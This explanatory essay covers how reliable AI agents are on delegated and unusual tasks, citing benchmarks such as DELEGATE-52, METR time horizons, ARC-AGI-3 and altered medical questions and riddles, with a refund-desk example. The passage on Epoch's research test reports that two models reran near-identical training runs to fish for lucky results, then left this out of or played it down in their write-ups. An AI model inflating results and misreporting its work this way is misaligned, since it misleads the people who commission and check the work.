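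After each round trip, a program written for that field compares the document with the original. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares them one by one. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score considerably.

All 19 models damaged the documents. The best was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average score was 96.8 out of 100 after the first round trip and 80.9 after the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 ended at 73.1 and GPT-5.4 at 71.5. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field in which most models met it, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Models did much worse on niche formats, such as music notation and textile patterns, and on ordinary prose.

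#### Do the errors multiply?

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 after one round trip. If each of the ten round trips had done the same proportional damage, it would have finished at about 72. It finished at 80.9, so errors accumulated more slowly than a constant rate would imply. The same is true of the other leading models. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 94.3 after one round trip, which would compound to about 56 after ten, but it finished at 71.5.

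The most likely reason is that the damage is concentrated in certain documents. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip. These failures account for 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's total loss, but only 38% of its runs had even one in 20 interactions, so most documents never lost that much at once. Repetition may also have slowed the decline, since most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits and some edits were therefore repeated. A model can't delete the same line twice.

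Unlike steady wear, this pattern leaves most documents largely intact, but a principal who checks a few and finds nothing wrong could easily miss the ruined ones. A short trial is also a poor guide to how a model will do on a long task. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, scored almost the same after one round trip, at 91.5 and 91.1, but ended at 48.3 and 64.1.

Document length also matters. GPT-5.4 finished with a score of 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. In an extended test of 100 interactions with four models, scores kept falling, though more slowly, and even the best model dropped below 60.

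#### How far the result applies to real agents

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out the whole document after every edit. A good tool could avoid much of this copying when, for example, only one column of a ledger needs to change. The researchers therefore gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models scored 6 points lower on average with the tools, and GPT-5.4 scored 3 points lower. They still wrote out most files themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that this was not an optimised agent.

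Microsoft later qualified the findings in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and puts the loss for strong models at 19–34% over 20 interactions, and at under 1% for Python. It also says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking routines and specialised tools. This is plausible because a simple program could confirm that a ledger's total hasn't changed after a split, but Microsoft gives no figures for how much such measures help.

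The tested models date from March 2026 or earlier, so the absolute scores probably understate what current models can do. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 (GPT-4o) to 71.5 (GPT-5.4) in 16 months. The differences between fields may last longer. Laban and colleagues link them to training, which works best where a program can check the answer, as it can for code.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

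METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete, and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

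A time horizon thus measures difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, and may not be able to work unattended for two hours.

METR found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could succeed half the time on tasks of up to 2 hours and 17 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models could succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. The newer figure comes from a harder set of tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the increase is still very large.

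#### From 50% to 80% and 99%

Few principals would delegate a decision to an agent that gets it wrong half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way in 2025 to convert a 50% horizon into horizons at higher levels of success. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. This is the formula for repeated decisions again, with minutes in place of decisions. The chance of success halves with each additional horizon's worth of work:

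chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

An agent with a horizon of 27 hours has a 25% chance of succeeding at a 54-hour task. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours, which is 27 hours multiplied by log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32. For 99% success, the multiplier is 0.0145, which gives a task length of about 23 minutes.

With a constant failure rate, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. The measured figure was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Ord's model thus overestimated GPT-5's reliability on short tasks, giving an 80% horizon nearly twice as long as the measured one.

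If the newest models' success declines with task length in the same way as GPT-5's did, the estimates for them shrink too:

| Chance of success | Task length with a constant failure rate | Task length on a curve shaped like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

Neither 99% figure is a measurement. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace to those it measures.

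Another reason to distrust the 23-minute figure is that human time is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed on tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that took 2 minutes. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, the 30-minute tasks should have carried 15 times the risk. Both estimates for 99% success fall between 2 and 30 minutes.

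The level of the 50% horizon is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, examined the effect of errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend is much more certain than the level, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

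#### Some tasks always fail

Tasks of the same length vary in risk, though Ord's model also assumes that they are equally risky. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task, including tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. On tasks in that range, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks, rather than two thirds.

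This limits how much a principal can gain by letting an agent retry. Suppose a program can check the result, as is often possible with code. Three independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But if a third of the tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time, three attempts succeed on only about 62% of tasks, and more attempts can't raise that above 67%. Retrying would help even less at the refund desk, because the shop has no automatic check for whether a refund was justified.

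METR's main tasks also have answers that a program can score. Its November update added some tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

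### How often agents finish real research tasks at OpenAI

Benchmark tasks are self-contained, and their instructions are complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has estimates for the messier work that the company's own researchers give to agents. A task counts as a success if the agent completes it without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

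| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months. They also fell less steeply with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. Tasks in the longer band take about twice as long, so at a constant failure rate their success rate would be roughly the square of the shorter band's. For October that would be 21%, but the actual rate was 35%. As with GPT-5 on METR's tasks, some long tasks seem well within the agents' abilities, while some shorter ones are beyond them.

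The type of task affected success more than its length did. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. Monitoring a training run mostly means comparing readings with what the researcher expects, and resembles the routine cases at the refund desk.

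OpenAI's agents succeeded far less often than METR's horizon would imply. An agent with a 27-hour horizon and a constant failure rate should complete over 90% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons at 80% success extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one, which was about 12 minutes by his figures. He estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But the 4.9 to 8.7 hours calculated above are 25 to 43 times as long as 12 minutes, so the gap is large by either method.

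Several explanations are possible. METR cautions that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents score much lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. METR also times people who are new to the task, and an experienced employee would finish it faster, so a task that counts as 27 hours at METR might count as considerably less at OpenAI. Some of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over may also be impossible, which would lower the success rate regardless of the agent's ability.

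Tests by the research group Epoch AI are consistent with OpenAI's rates. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

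## How far does accuracy fall on unusual cases?

The refund desk's figures are based on assumed accuracy of 98% on routine requests and only 60% on unusual ones. A real gap of this kind is difficult to measure because unusual cases are often harder in other ways too. Refunding half of a two-for-one offer that was paid for partly with store credit involves several rules, while refunding a jumper in the wrong size involves only one. If the agent gets the jumper right and the offer wrong, the cause may be the unfamiliar combination of rules or just the extra steps.

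How easily the shop can detect these errors depends on whether the extra steps or the unfamiliarity causes them. The extra steps would also make the agent fail on complicated requests that arrive every day, so the shop would soon notice. But if unfamiliarity is the cause, the agent can pass every test the shop has thought of and still fail on the next new kind of request.

Comparisons between exams and practice usually mix the two causes. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) contrasts models' high scores on medical licensing exams with their limited success at making recommendations for real emergency-room patients. Emergency cases are less familiar than exam questions, but they also differ in many other ways, such as not coming with a list of possible answers. A better test changes only one thing about a familiar task,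 as the shift ciphers described earlier do.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

This kind of test for language models goes back to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023), which created "counterfactual" versions of 11 tasks by changing an assumption behind each one. In one, the model had to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. The procedure of adding digits and carrying is the same, but 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. In another, the model had to judge whether chess openings were legal on a board where the knights and bishops had swapped places.

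A model could also fail because it misread the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added simple questions to test for this. GPT-4 and the other models they tested had some success on the changed tasks, but did substantially and consistently worse than on the originals.

Later models do better on tests of this type, as OpenAI's o1 did on the rarer shift ciphers.

### Medical questions without the expected answer

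Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to medicine. They sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the altered questions. Everything else stayed the same, so a model that had worked out the right treatment should have noticed that it was missing from the list and chosen the new option.

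Bedi and colleagues tested six models in March and April 2025 and asked each to reason step by step. Accuracy fell for all six on the altered questions, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. The table shows the two models with the smallest drops and the one with the largest.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points | Errors out of 68, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
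| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 | 5 and 11 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 | 3 and 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 | 13 and 39 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were the only reasoning models tested, meaning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The estimates are rough because they come from just 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's true drop in accuracy could plausibly be from 3 to 19 points.

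The alteration probably also makes the questions harder. A model that is unsure can pick whichever option looks best on an original question, but on an altered one it has to be confident enough to reject every specific option. Doctors would find that harder too, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any, so the drop may overstate the effect of unfamiliarity.

A model's accuracy can fall by fewer points than another's while its errors grow by a larger factor. o3-mini had the highest accuracy of the three on the original questions, but its errors rose almost fivefold, while Llama's tripled. These counts are too small to rank the models, but they illustrate that a model that makes few errors on familiar questions can make several times as many when the questions change.

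The 38-point gap assumed for the refund desk happens to match the largest drop in the study. If the gap were about 9 points, as it was for DeepSeek-R1, the agent would decide 89 of the 100 unusual requests correctly and make 29 errors a day in total, half as many as with the 38-point gap. After the botched product launch, its errors would rise to 47 a day instead of 134.

Some tests find no drop. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), the models did as well on questions that experts had just written as on published ones. However, scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference to appear. The design also mainly checks whether models have memorised published answers, and a newly written question about a common disorder is still a routine case.

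The few errors in the genetics study clustered in questions that required conditional probability calculations or covered areas where scientific knowledge was changing. On the hardest questions, different models often gave the same wrong answer. A shop using a second model to check the first might therefore catch fewer errors on unusual requests than it expected.

### Games with unstated rules

The altered medical questions still look like exam questions, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on games that come with no instructions. The non-profit ARC Prize launched this benchmark of 135 small games in March 2026. The agent has to work out what its moves do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win.

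As The Decoder explained at the launch, an ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person, not on the share of games it wins. The formula squares the ratio of human to agent actions, so an agent that finishes a level with twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. The baseline for each level is roughly the middle result among people playing the game for the first time. If five people complete a level, ARC Prize uses the number of actions taken by the third best.

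Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. The later results come from ARC Prize's own table:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

#### How much the setup matters

Part of this rise comes from the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a setup that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to fit its context window. OpenAI had already noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high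 when it kept its reasoning.

The standard setup gives a fairer comparison between companies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists the latest standard scores as 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. These are far higher than the launch scores.

A well-designed agent can also score well with a weaker model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent around an open model and ran it for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tests each guess about a game's rules with a short series of moves, then saves the confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files for later use. The best version scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. A shop should therefore test the whole agent it plans to use, because the model's published score may come from a very different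 setup.

#### From games to refund requests

ARC-AGI-3 has no familiar version of each game, so it can't show how far accuracy falls, but it does reveal differences between models that older tests miss. ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in a format that dates from 2019, is much more familiar to today's models. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, two points behind GPT-6.2. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. The games are harder as well as less familiar, so unfamiliarity can't be the only reason for the low scores. But a principal who chose the cheaper model because it did almost as well on the older puzzles would get a much weaker agent for new situations.

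A high score on the games is also only partial evidence about business decisions. A player can try a move and learn from the result without losing much, but the refund agent can't pay a doubtful claim just to find out whether it was fraudulent. Every game has a fixed goal for the agent to discover, whereas a gap in the refund policy may concern something the shop hasn't decided yet.

### Research that no one has published

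In research, the agent also has to judge for itself whether it has succeeded. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new technique for the later stages of training an AI model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that researchers published in January 2026 and that the models had not seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

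On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods Sol copied. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances to get a good result by luck. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely. Anyone who commissioned this work would have had to check all of it.

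Much of the gap between 15% and 100% comes from the difficulty of carrying out SDPO rather than from unfamiliarity with it, because models that knew about the method also failed to match it. Epoch tried two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text.

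The human side of the comparison is also unusually strong, because Epoch chose a method that had worked, SDPO, to represent 100%. Other researchers may have used as much computing time on similar problems and found nothing worth publishing, so a typical human team might also score well below 100%.

#### Two papers and their original authors

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on broader questions. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, was given the main research question from each of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. For each question, it had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agent's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

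The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions similar to those the original authors had taken. They abandoned the most ambitious directions within ten hours, after trying them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human graders would later raise, the agents added caveats and kept the same direction. They left more than half the model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

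In the two projects, the agents coped with the familiar work of writing and running code but not with the less familiar work of deciding what to try next. This comparison is rough. Code is also much easier to check than a research plan, so unfamiliarity may not be the main reason for the difference.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the sample was only two papers. The team also has a known position in the debate about whether AI will soon improve itself. Still, the low grades are probably not just bad luck. Conference reviewers often disagree about borderline papers, but these two graders had spent months on the same questions and were confident in their verdicts.

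### Requests that a policy doesn't settle

Customer-service benchmarks are closer to the refund desk, but they are hard to use for measuring a drop in accuracy. Some tests in Context2Agent Bench delete a decisive clause from a rule, which makes a ticket unusual without making it longer. These tests come close to a matched comparison, but the deletion also changes the correct response, because the agent now has to hold back or escalate. A failure may therefore show that the agent decides cases it should leave alone, rather than that it decides badly. DRIP-R's ambiguous return requests have no single correct answer to score against.

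The shop could make a matched test from its own records by taking 200 past requests that its policy clearly settled and changing one detail in each, so that the request looks unfamiliar but the same rule still applies. The wrong-size jumper might become a wrong-size falconry glove. A clerk would confirm that the right answer hadn't changed, and the agent would then decide both versions. If it got 98% of the originals and 89% of the altered requests right, the margin of error on the second figure would be about four points either way, which is precise enough to tell a 9-point drop from a 38-point one.

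This test would cover only requests that are unusual on the surface. The shop could test requests that combine rules in a new way by comparing them with common requests that involve the same number of rules. For requests that the policy doesn't cover at all, the shop would first have to decide how it wanted them handled.

### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

The drop in accuracy on unusual cases has shrunk very quickly on tasks with clear feedback. The best models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to almost 100% in less than six months, and the better setup explains only part of that increase. In the medical study, the two reasoning models had the smallest drops in accuracy. Models still had difficulty with unfamiliar formats, such as the textile patterns in DELEGATE-52, in the spring of 2026.

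The research results are less encouraging, but they may soon be out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% in Epoch's test. Its generation scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, and OpenAI's next generation scored 99.95% two months later. GPT-6 Astra also beat Sol on Epoch's task, but Owen and Bye attribute that score mostly to the model's memory of SDPO, so it doesn't show that the newer model is better at inventing methods. A fair test would need a method that GPT-6 Astra has never seen.

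Improvements in the most advanced models don't immediately reach the agents that organisations use. A refund desk with 1,000 requests a day has good reason to choose a cheap model, and several cheap models released in the autumn of 2026 still scored below 6% on ARC-AGI-3. The desk's accuracy may therefore fall much further on unusual cases than the best published results suggest.

Models are also getting better at learning from experience, which would make new kinds of cases familiar sooner. In Epoch's *EBR-bench*, a model plays the same board game ten times. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over the ten games. A refund agent could learn this way only if it kept a record of earlier cases and someone told it which decisions had been wrong.

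### Do people do worse too?

People can also find unfamiliar tasks harder. Most would be slow at adding in base 9, for example. Wu and colleagues did not test this, but they expected people to do worse mainly when short of time.

In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell tested people and three of OpenAI's GPT models on puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver has to change another string in the same way. Some puzzles used the normal alphabet and others used an alphabet in scrambled order. People did well on both, but the models did much worse with the scrambled alphabets. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the models' difficulty was counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, and that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved such puzzles. Part of the gap between people and models therefore came from the tools the models had.

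The best models now outperform the typical person on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The human figures come from a controlled study of 458 people, described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, but someone picked at random might fail many of them. As momom2, a forum commenter, pointed out, a game qualified if at least two of ten testers solved it, and the baseline counts only the people who succeeded.

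The shop needs to know how accurately its own clerks would handle the unusual requests. If they, like the agent, would get only 60% right, handing them those requests would take time without reducing errors. If they would get 85% right, it would prevent 25 errors a day. Clerks may do better than the agent because they can ask a manager what the shop wants, but the two people who judged ambiguous returns for DRIP-R disagreed substantially, so the shop can't assume they will. It could give its clerks the same 200 pairs of requests and compare their drop in accuracy with the agent's.

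## Why does accuracy fall on unusual cases?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the drop in accuracy on unusual cases, each with a different remedy. An agent that fails because it has seen too few similar cases may do better with a larger model or a record of past decisions. Neither will help if the shop never decided how it wanted unusual cases handled.

Suppose a woman asks the shop to take back an unopened coffee machine worth $120. Her brother bought it for her birthday three weeks ago and has since died. The shop accepts unopened goods within 30 days, but its policy requires the buyer to show the card used to pay. Whoever wrote the policy had stolen cards in mind and didn't consider that a buyer might have died. The agent could get this request wrong for any of five reasons.

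| Explanation | When errors should be most common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | New cases differ from those used in training or testing | Training and testing on the new cases |
| Scarce examples | The training data contain few similar cases | More examples, larger models, access to past decisions |
| Pull towards a familiar answer | The case looks like a common one that has a different answer | More reasoning before answering |
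| Incomplete rules | The written rule omits an exception | A decision from the principal |
| Missing facts | The right answer depends on something the agent can't see | Asking or investigating |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case. Distribution shift is more general than the others because it describes when a system is likely to fail but doesn't identify the mechanism.

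### Distribution shift

A test score is a good guide to future performance if the test cases and the future cases come from the same source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what is still guaranteed when they don't. Their result covers systems that choose between two answers, such as paying and refusing:

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + distance between old and new cases + error that no single rule can avoid

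In symbols, with eₙ and eₒ for the system's error rates on new and old cases:

eₙ ≤ eₒ + ½d + λ

Two decision rules that the system could have learned may disagree at different rates on old and new cases. The term ½d, half the distance between old and new cases, is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error (the error rate on old cases plus the error rate on new ones) that any single rule could achieve. When someone estimates d from a sample of cases, the bound also needs a small allowance for sampling error.

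The proof compares the system with the best single rule. On new cases, the system can be wrong only where it disagrees with the best rule or where the best rule is itself wrong. The system disagrees with the best rule at most ½d more often on new cases than on old ones, by the definition of d. On old cases, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

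In the coffee machine example, one possible rule is to refuse any refund without the buyer's card. Another is to refuse without the card unless the buyer has died. The two rules lead to the same decision whenever the buyer is alive, but to different decisions on every request like the sister's. If the new cases are all like hers, ½d is 100%. If the agent's error rate on routine requests is 2%, the bound on its error rate for the new cases is 102% plus λ, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

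The bound is just as loose for the wrong-size falconry glove, because a system could also learn a rule that treats only falconry gloves differently. Yet the agent would probably get the glove right, since the ordinary returns rule covers it. A large distance is therefore a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show whether the difference is harmful.

Another difficulty is that measuring the last term, λ, usually requires the right answers to at least some of the new cases, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out. But a shop that had those answers could measure the agent's error on the same cases directly.

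The distance is more useful in practice because estimating it doesn't require right answers. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a version of it by training a program to tell old cases from new ones. If the program succeeds easily, the two sets are far apart. The shop could run such a program every week and recheck its agent whenever the requests changed, for example after the botched product launch. The program would not show whether the agent was handling the new requests badly.

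### Too few examples

In an influential 2020 paper, *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman gave an account of why rare cases matter so much. Many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning a large number of categories that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the cases.

Suppose the shop's 100 unusual requests a day are spread evenly over 36,500 kinds, so that each kind comes up once a year on average. About 37% of today's unusual requests would then be of a kind that didn't come up at all in the past year, and another 37% would be of a kind that came up exactly once. (Both figures are e⁻¹, from the standard formula for rare random events.)

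When a category has only one example, a system has no way to distinguish a real rule from a mistake. Feldman proved that when there is a long tail of rare categories, a system has to memorise such examples anyway to get close to the best possible accuracy, because together they cover too many future cases to ignore.

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues measured how a scarcity of relevant training documents affects language models' accuracy. They took a large set of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. To check that the documents were the cause, the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of them, and its accuracy on the affected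 questions fell. Letting models look up relevant documents reduced the problem.

This explanation predicts that larger models will do better on rare cases, and the 2026 experiment on task frequency described earlier found that they do. A lack of examples also matters less than it did in 2023. The latest results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best models can make up for this when they get clear feedback.

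The sister's request is rare at the shop, but the internet has plenty of material on gifts, refunds and the affairs of people who have died, so a modern model probably has enough general knowledge to handle it. Examples of the shop's own decisions are scarce. One recorded refund of this kind might be enough, but if nobody recorded it, a larger model would not help.

### The pull of the familiar answer

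A shortage of examples should make a model err more often on rare cases, but it doesn't explain why the model would favour one particular wrong answer. The way language models are trained might explain this. They learn to predict the next word in ordinary text, so their answers may drift towards whatever usually follows a question of that sort. People who ask the refund desk for a refund without the buyer's card are usually told that the buyer must get in touch, so the agent might tell the sister to ask her brother to contact the shop.

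*Embers of Autoregression*, the 2023 study that tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, predicted from the way developers train models that accuracy would depend on the probability of the answer, and less on that of the question. It predicted this even for ciphers, where how common the decoded sentence is in ordinary writing should make no difference because there is exactly one correct solution. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

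Reasoning models are more accurate, but the first of them, o1, still did worse when the correct answer was unlikely. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* reports that o1 decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller. o1 also wrote more reasoning before reaching the unlikely answers, even when it got them right.

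#### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) separated unfamiliarity from difficulty by making familiar questions easier. It changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

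| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine AI models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the altered questions much easier, so the models' drop of 34 points can't be due to extra difficulty. In 91% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. To test memory, Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the opening of each original riddle and asked them to complete it word for word. The more closely the models had memorised a riddle, the better they did on it and the worse they did on its altered version. A shortage of examples can't easily explain this, because the errors were more likely when the models had seen more of the original.

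The size of the drop is less certain. Some altered riddles, such as one asking how a girl is using a book that she is reading, are so strange that anyone might suspect a trick or a typing error. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that expecting a trick may be statistically reasonable, since most text in that form has one. They also ran every model without its extended reasoning mode and asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation, which gave the models little opportunity to correct a first guess. Gemini 3.1 Pro still switched to a literal answer on most of the altered riddles.

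#### Other signs of the same pull

Other tests have found the same type of error:

- *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 famous logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were almost perfect on the originals, but did worse than people on the altered puzzles and often repeated the memorised solution.
- *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version of the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which contestants should famously switch doors. The altered version makes switching wrong, but several models still recommended it.
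- *ReverseMath* (2026) turns mathematics problems around so that they ask for a different quantity. In one case a model correctly worked out the new answer, −1, and then replaced it with 20, the answer to the original problem. The calculation it gave for this, 100 − |−1|, doesn't even equal 20.

*ReverseMath* also found that models gave the original answer less often when the problem came from a newer benchmark. This supports memorization as the cause, since older problems have had more time to get into training data.

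In these cases the model usually has the knowledge it needs. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about whether to walk or drive to a nearby place. Walking is normally sensible, but not if the place is a car wash. Models averaged 40% on questions with a hidden physical constraint like this, although they can state that a car wash requires a car. A model might correct such a mistake by reconsidering the question, but not by looking up more information.

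The pull should therefore be weaker in agents that reason at length. It is still a risk for a busy refund desk, because a small model and short reasoning save the shop money, and because many unusual requests look like ordinary ones. The sister's email, for example, differs from a common type of request by one clause.

### Rules that leave something out

An agent could avoid this mistake and still refuse her. It might reply that it is sorry for her loss but the policy requires the buyer's card. Here the agent has noticed what is unusual about the request and applied the rule anyway. The wording of a refusal can therefore help the shop work out its cause.

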